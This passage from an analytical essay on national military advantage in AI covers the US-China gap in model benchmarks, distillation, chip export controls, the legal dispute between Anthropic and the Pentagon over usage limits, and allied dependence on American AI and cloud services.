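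The argument works less well outside the most complex systems. Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), points out that governments resort to export controls because technical barriers are not high enough, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which countries can buy what they cannot make. Drones challenge the argument more. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier predictions of drone wars looked "surreal", since drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed infrastructure that most countries lacked. He was right that jamming would be a serious problem, but cheap, simple drones spread anyway as their makers found ways around jamming, and Ukraine and Russia now make drones by the million. Even Andrea Gilli said in the same interview that how a technology is used matters most in war.

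### Which precedent fits which use

An AI model is much easier to copy than a jet engine. A thief who steals a model's parameters can run it at once on suitable hardware, without having to learn how to build it, as a thief with an engine's plans would. Distillation gives a rival part of the model's ability without any theft. The Gillis' argument applies better to the work behind a model, since making advanced chips and training a frontier model both depend on long experience. It also applies to AI inside complex weapons, such as software that lets a stealth fighter direct a group of drones. Such a lead could last for many years, but it would belong mainly to the aerospace industry rather than the AI labs.

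Electricity is the closest precedent for AI in decision support, logistics and the other office work of a military. General models can improve many of these tasks a little, but each improvement requires someone to change a procedure. Lower-level commanders are likely to resist, as some naval officers resisted radio, because a tool that lets headquarters see and decide more reduces their authority. For this work, a few months' lead in the labs should matter less than the supply of engineers who can adapt models to particular jobs.

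Aircraft carriers are the better guide to drone swarms, because several countries can get the hardware and software, and the gains go to those willing to reorganise around them. A force that already excels at the older way of fighting is most at risk of missing those gains, and that describes the US Air Force better than any other. Image recognition is at the easy end of Horowitz's scale. It spreads fast and requires little organisational change, so neither the labs' lead nor a talent for reform should give a country a lasting advantage.

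An AI capability would be comparable to nuclear weapons only if it were powerful in small quantities, usable without much reorganisation and hard for rivals to obtain. Few military uses of AI meet even two of these conditions. A model that can break into well-defended networks probably comes closest, since a small team can use it without changing how an army or navy works. It is much less certain how long rivals would take to get a similar model.

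## How large the lead is and how fast it spreads

On broad tests of ability, the best Chinese models of 2026 have mostly been four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some well-known estimates put the gap at a few weeks or a few percent, but they come from tests of different things. The longer estimates are probably a better guide to the gap on the hard, unfamiliar work that a military would want from a frontier model.

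### How evaluators measure the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The index uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer overlapping sets of questions, the method can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. In the simplest version, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. In the index, the AI models are the students and the benchmarks are the questions. Epoch also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, as the pseudonymous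 blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The method can compare models that did not take all the same tests, and a benchmark that every model does well on has little effect on the result.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the simplest version. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested so far. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, puts the model about eight months behind the frontier because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. CAISI gave equal weight to mathematics, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, software engineering and cyber tasks, and chose its tests before seeing any results.

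Stanford University's 2026 AI Index came to a very different conclusion. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464.

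### Why the results disagree

Arena measures which answers people prefer. Most visitors ask for things that many models do well, so the votes are weak evidence about tasks that only the best model can do. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and a 39-point lead means people should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure is harder to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 points from every score would leave the predicted votes unchanged but increase the gap to 8.4 percent.

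CAISI's results also depend heavily on the choice of tests. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
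| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model is nearly level on the public tests but far behind on the private ones, partly because scores near 100 percent leave little room for a difference. Comparing the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, adjusts for this. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-Bench but 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2, so high scores explain only part of the pattern. Another possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions are all over the internet. The private tests may also need abilities that the Chinese model lacks. In its own report, DeepSeek left out both private tests and rated its model level with American ones that were only two months old.

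NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found something similar in late 2025. Moonshot AI's model scored 93 percent in one mathematics competition, where GPT-5 scored 92 percent, but it scored 56 percent on SWE-Bench to GPT-5's 63 percent. A military headquarters would mostly give a model long, unpublished tasks, so results on private tests and practical work are probably more relevant than scores in competition mathematics.

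Percentages and months are also hard to compare. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap shrank from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's scores are rising. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

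Even on a single index, the lag in months depends on how it is measured. Epoch estimated that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026, but the gap in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which falls between GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 and the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored that November. Its lag was therefore between five and eight months. Differences of a month or two between published estimates mean very little.

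### Kimi K3 and the latest figures

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and some commentators concluded that the United States had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's web-page coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, contrary to the conventional wisdom that it was six to eight months behind.

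Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), and none tested work with very long documents. The results support the claim that K3 could code about as well as the best American models, but not a claim about overall ability.

scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Epoch score was preliminary, but K3 had also done worse on a set of very hard mathematics problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2 percent against an average of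 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that it matches an Anthropic model from June on simulated computer networks, a lag of about four months. But it is well behind the newest American models. In early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3 had looked almost level on the same index in July, which suggests that it had caught up with the Americans shortly before their next round of releases. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026),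 had put the gap at a record low of around 3 percent in October.

### Models that the labs hold back

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but labs have stronger ones. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April and did not release it to the public then. Fable 5, the first publicly released Anthropic model with a similar score, came out in June. So for about three and a half months, the best American model was better than any public comparison could show.

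Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and nobody outside those labs knows how good they are. scaling01 guesses that the gap between unreleased and released models is larger at US labs, because they test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month, and because they have been holding back models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities.

scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese labs will need to match Mythos Preview. This forward-looking gap can differ a lot from the usual backward-looking one, which measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If Chinese scores keep rising at the recent rate, they will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90 percent range of about nine to 14 months. That estimate relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on a straight trend line, and K3.1 Pro's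 results on cyber tasks suggest that Chinese labs could get there sooner, at least in that field. Still, the forward-looking gap is the one that matters to a military planner who wants to know how long a new capability will remain exclusive.

Even if the home country's armed forces cannot use an unreleased model, the lab can use it to speed up its own research.

### Ideas and open weights

The lead is only a few months partly because rivals learn so much from the leading labs. Publications spread the main ideas, as Dotterrer argued, and a rival can learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, along with a paper on its method. Followers avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments, which alone may explain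 why Chinese scores have recently risen faster than American ones on some indexes.

Open-weight release lets others run the finished model themselves. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this channel spreads the work of Chinese labs more than that of American ones. It matters most to countries that have no leading lab. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier, any military with suitable hardware is roughly four months behind in access to models. The American lead in access over Russia or Iran is then hardly longer than the lead over China. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

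This channel depends on Chinese companies choosing to publish their models' weights, and they could stop. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish its weights until November. If Chinese labs or their government decided to keep the best models closed, as American labs do, the PLA could presumably still get them, while most other armed forces would fall further behind.

### Distillation and theft

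To distil a rival's model, a lab needs many of that model's answers. The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning steps, because reasoning is expensive to develop but cheaper to imitate. Distillation is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. American labs object when competitors distil their models on a large scale in violation of their terms of use.

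Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, and in April the White House described "industrial-scale campaigns". China's government rejects the accusations as American "hegemonism" and says US firms do the same. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 through distillation.

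A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences provides some evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones. The team got around the identities the models were trained to give, then asked them what they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max replied that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 replied that OpenAI had created it. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, takes these answers as confirmation of distillation. They are suggestive, but a model can also pick up such answers without deliberate distillation, because the internet contains so much text written by ChatGPT and Claude.

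How much distillation contributes is harder to establish. A White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, warned that it lets foreign firms release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". This would fit CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model did much better on public tests than on private ones. Cheung concludes that distillation is important to China's AI industry but "not decisive". The best evidence so far may be a delay at the Chinese lab Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.ai needed the outputs of American models to stay on schedule.

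Labs cannot completely prevent distillation while they sell access to their models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April 2026 that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. A Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites thinks the companies' terms against distillation are practically unenforceable, because distillation copies what a model does and copyright only protects how something is expressed.

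Stealing a model's parameters would be worse for the leader than distillation, because it works even on models the lab has never released. It would erase the lead in that generation of models, although the thief would not have learned how to build the next one. The US accusations of 2026 concern distillation rather than stolen parameters.

### Chinese military researchers and American models

At the end of July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own defence systems. The story, which Aaj TV carried as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), draws on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases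 with military links.

The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA's missile force. The unit's researchers wanted AI to summarise the source code of military software, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and trained Chinese models on the summaries. These smaller models could run entirely inside the military's networks, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of their summaries.

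Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that could monitor social media. A team at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the paramilitary People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team corrected the weaker answers by hand before training its own model on them, and reported that the model improved greatly.

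Two other papers describe uses of distillation closer to combat. In 2024 the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described how to distil an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video and help with navigation and targeting even after losing its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to run target recognition on battlefield hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These papers are evidence that the PLA wants to use distillation, but much weaker evidence that it depends on American labs, because Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher in either case.

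PLA researchers have studied how to remove the hidden watermarks that could reveal where a distilled model came from. In January 2026 the Army Engineering University published a paper on how to stop others from extracting the abilities of Chinese models through distillation.

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI, the Pentagon and the PLA did not respond to requests for comment.

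Cheung notes that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments with American models from 2023 and 2024 and represent the minimum of what the PLA can do now. Chinese open-weight models have also improved greatly since then, and a unit starting the same project today could use one as the teacher without sending anything to an American company. The papers show that a military can extract a particular skill from a foreign model and run it on its own machines, without waiting for domestic labs to catch up in general. There is no evidence in them that the PLA gets the full ability of a frontier model this way, and Reuters notes that a distilled model inherits only selected skills and cannot fully match the broad intelligence of a frontier system.

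### Compute

Compute spreads less than any other part of a lead. Anyone can copy an idea or a file of parameters at almost no cost, but each chip has to be manufactured and is unavailable to others while in use. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to The Next Web. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion for China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state spending.

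A model trained with much more compute may be only slightly better. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4 and that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, though it warns that these numbers are speculative. Grok 4 came out about two months earlier and scored only two points higher, despite using over thirty times as much compute by these estimates. Chinese labs have had to use compute efficiently, and followers can avoid the leader's mistakes. More compute still helps a lab try more ideas and train larger models.

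The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for several years, but it has both tightened and loosened the restrictions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that since 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Buyers in China must prevent anyone with ties to a foreign military from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026).

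That condition is easy to get around without violating it. A civilian lab can train a model on permitted chips and the PLA can then acquire the model, as it has already tried to do with models from DeepSeek and others that trained on US-designed chips, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

Chinese companies have also obtained chips outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. Quartz (2026) reports that this may have allowed Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later the Commerce Department issued guidance that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are. Smuggling is another route, and it is hard to stop. Russian drone makers, for example, buy small Nvidia processors on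 the grey market. A few crates of processors are easy to hide, but a cluster that can train a frontier model needs many thousands of chips in one place with a large power supply. Smuggling therefore probably helps militaries run models more than it helps labs train them.

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could rent time on chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences before such data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses overseas access entirely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because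 it rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already late, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Longer intervals between releases increase a lab's lag even if its models are no worse. Suppose a lab's model is five months behind the frontier at release, and the lab releases its next model six months later. The lag grows to 11 months just before that next release and averages eight. With releases every 12 months, the lag grows from five months to 17 and averages 11. The gap for China as a whole should grow less, because dozens of labs release models at different times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months.

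These forecasts are only a few weeks old, and Chinese labs have several ways to respond. Meituan has trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models three or four times as large. China also has plenty of electricity for new data centres, whereas an overstretched grid may slow American ones. But the rule and the safeguards against distillation arrived at almost the same time, and they reinforce each other, because a lab that cannot copy a rival's reasoning needs more compute to develop its own.

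### Why compute limits military use

Labs need compute to train a model, and users need more each time they run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just storing them takes 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of twenty H200 chips. Storing them less precisely could halve that. A cluster of that size can serve many people at once, but a military that wants agents to read every intercepted message or check thousands of possible plans will need many clusters.

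Two countries could have equally good models but very different fielded capability. scaling01 argues that in an all-out war, it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older, slower ones, because that determines how many copies of a model it can run and how fast they work. A rival can't reduce this lead in compute by downloading or distilling a model.

A military cannot always pool its chips, because classified work needs hardware on separate networks and forces in the field often have to carry their own. This is one reason the PLA is interested in distilling models into smaller ones. China's central and local governments subsidise research into making models small enough to run on drones and satellites.

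The shortage of chips is unlikely to stop China's armed forces from running frontier models for their most important tasks. In a war, the government could take over as many civilian data centres as it needed, and running models for a few headquarters would use a small part of the country's compute. Scarcity would matter more if AI spread through the whole force, with agents working for every staff officer and analyst. Neither the Chinese nor the American military is close to that yet. As long as both are limited more by their ability to adopt AI than by their supply of chips, extra American chips add little to what US forces can do. The advantage from those chips will grow if adoption speeds up.

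## Whether a military can use the labs in its own country

Private companies own the leading American models and decide whom to supply and on what terms. The US military has to buy access from them, persuade them to offer better terms or use the law to compel them. Until 2026 it relied almost entirely on buying and persuading.

Most AI companies were willing to sell to the Pentagon. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they saw it as an attractive customer despite its contract law and slow procurement. But some companies refuse. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. Maven continued because other companies could also build its computer vision models.

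### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

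In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide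 Claude without restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

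Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, when the 180 days ended. Within a month, the contractors learned they could disregard the warning for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

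### Who should set the limits

Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, though he argues that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argues that such surveillance may be legal only because the law has not caught up.

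According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from decisions about targets. It objected to a private company having a say. Hegseth and Trump argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

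Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude or block a prohibited use.

If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the limits would have barely affected it in early 2026, but they could restrict it more later. Autonomy is one of the main military uses of AI, and someone will have to decide whether models have become reliable enough for it. Anthropic's terms would give the company a large say in that decision, while the Pentagon's terms would let the military decide alone, within the law. The two sides tried to compromise, but Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's last draft would have let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

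### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic because the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

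Lin concluded that the government was illegally punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. If Hegseth believed the company was a saboteur, threatening to force it to keep supplying Claude made little sense. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers.

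The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential and refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The two conflicting rulings left contractors free to use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

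On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It saw the designation as a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, rather than as punishment for speech, as Lin had (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

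Because the laws are separate, Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the designation in Washington. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, since the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

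Neither court had to decide whether the government can compel a lab to supply a model without the lab's restrictions. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose to exclude Anthropic instead. The act might cover an existing model, but it is much less clear that it could force a company to train a new one the way the Pentagon wants. The company's engineers could also resign. So far, the US government has shown that it can punish a lab for refusing its terms, but not that it can make an unwilling lab supply the model it wants.

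### What switching models costs

Some users replaced Claude quickly. The Treasury removed it within about a week, and a contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model. A Pentagon official said the military had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

Removing Claude was harder where other software depended on it. The government gave itself six months, and its forces kept using Claude in operations against Iran. Trade associations told the court in California that the ban had thrown their members' workflows into disarray and that some would have to re-engineer their products to keep their military contracts. These groups supported Anthropic and had an interest in stressing the disruption. But the Air Force also backed away from its September deadline, which suggests that removal was harder than the Pentagon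 had expected, although the litigation may also have contributed.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. No other supplier had an equivalent model, and senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. A recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

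None of this evidence measures how much capability the military lost. But it suggests estimating a lab's value to a military as its lead over the best supplier still available, plus the losses from switching. Suppose the best American lab is two months ahead of the second-best and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. A US military that lost access to the best lab would fall back two months, but could still get models five months ahead of China's. The loss would be much greater if the best lab had a capability that no other American lab could match for a year.

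The loss can also be gradual. A model that already runs on the military's own systems keeps working after its developer leaves, and Anthropic could not switch Claude off. The military can keep using the old version if its contract allows, but it won't get the next one. If a model runs on the developer's servers, though, the military can lose access overnight.

### Owning the system and renting the model

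Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that armed forces own the system around a model and treat the model as a replaceable part. They use "decision sovereignty" to mean that the state keeps control over how AI informs its decisions, even when companies supply the models. The state would decide which model gets which task, when to upgrade or go back to an earlier version, which uses to prohibit and who approves an action.

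In Wei and Shu's design, incoming data first gets a label showing its source and reliability. One or more commercial models then produce summaries or options in a standard format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on any one company's product. State-controlled software chooses between models and switches to another if one fails. A separate layer applies the military's own rules, and authorized people approve anything consequential. The system logs all of this, including the model version. Wei and Shu also suggest that buyers ask whether a mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification.

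Wei and Shu propose a design but ran no experiments to test it. Some of that design was already in place for Claude, since the Pentagon tested each version and Anthropic could not change a model after delivery. But the Pentagon had no quick way to replace Claude in all the software that contractors had built around it.

Making models replaceable has drawbacks that Wei and Shu say little about. Engineers adjust instructions and tools to how a particular model behaves, and a standard format may leave out what the best model does better than its rivals. The military would also have to pay for, test and secure a second model that it hopes not to need. For routine staff work, replaceability is probably worth these drawbacks, because several companies sell models of similar quality. But no design can make a model replaceable if it has no equal, as the NSA's attachment to Mythos shows.

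A military that can easily swap models doesn't need any particular lab much, so losing one would do it little harm. It benefits more from having several good labs to choose from. The United States is in a strong position because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier, provided that they don't all refuse the same thing. Being able to swap models also makes it easier to install a better one when it appears, which would help a military get more from its country's lead in AI.

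### Israel and borrowed technology

Israel has a strong software industry and builds its own targeting systems, but it has no frontier lab. Its armed forces get much of their computing power and general-purpose AI from American companies. After the invasion of Gaza began in October 2023, the army's internal cloud ran short of capacity. The colonel in charge of the army's computing centre later said commercial cloud services had made operations much more effective, according to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet.

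An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that by March 2024, the Israeli military was using AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could check against its own targeting systems. The increase was from a low base, and it doesn't measure how much the tools helped. But Israel expanded its use this much in about six months without a leading lab of its own, and it combined rented services with systems it had designed for its own needs.

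In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had reviewed the report, found evidence supporting parts of it, and disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

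Microsoft and Anthropic both objected to mass surveillance, but Microsoft had much more control. The data was on its own servers, so it could end the service, while Anthropic had only a contract to rely on.

The restriction probably did limited damage to Israel's military. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Storage is easy to replace because several companies offer it. An army that depended on one company's frontier model for urgent work could be hurt more by a similar restriction.

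Israel had tried to protect itself against this. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract (Project Nimbus) with Google and Amazon. The Guardian later reported that the contract forbids the companies from cutting off Israeli government bodies, even if those bodies violate the companies' usual terms of service. Such a clause is useful if a company changes its mind, but it gives little protection if the US government orders the company to stop.

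### The power to withdraw access

The United States can use other countries' dependence on its technology as leverage, and has done so in wartime. In March 2025 the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia, and Ukraine temporarily lost access to commercial satellite images it received through a US government programme. In 2026 the administration also briefly cut off foreigners' access to Mythos.

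Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier labs should try to make their dependence on American labs mutual. They could build data centres for the labs and ask in return for the same access to frontier models as the US market gets. A lab with expensive data centres abroad would have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that access. Leicht prefers such deals to agreements with the US government, because the government can bring unrelated disputes into the negotiations. For example, it raised food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain.

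Such a deal would help a country's economy more than its military. Leicht expects access equal to the US government's to be much harder to negotiate, because it is a matter of national security. Such access would require shared security standards, including rules about ties to China. An ally's military could therefore be using the ordinary commercial version while US forces had a better one.

The alternative is to build a frontier model, which Leicht estimates would cost a group of allies about $500 billion over four years. Several rich democracies together could afford that, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would currently agree to pay its share, and the United States might press them to stop. A cheaper project that stays a few months behind by learning from American models would depend on continued access to them.

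Open-weight models limit how much the United States can gain by withdrawing access. A country with enough chips of its own could switch to one and lose only a few months of AI progress. The loss would be greater if the country also relied on American data centres, or if it used a closed model for something that no open model could do. Each cut-off also gives other customers a reason to look for alternatives, including Chinese ones.

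### How China can direct its companies

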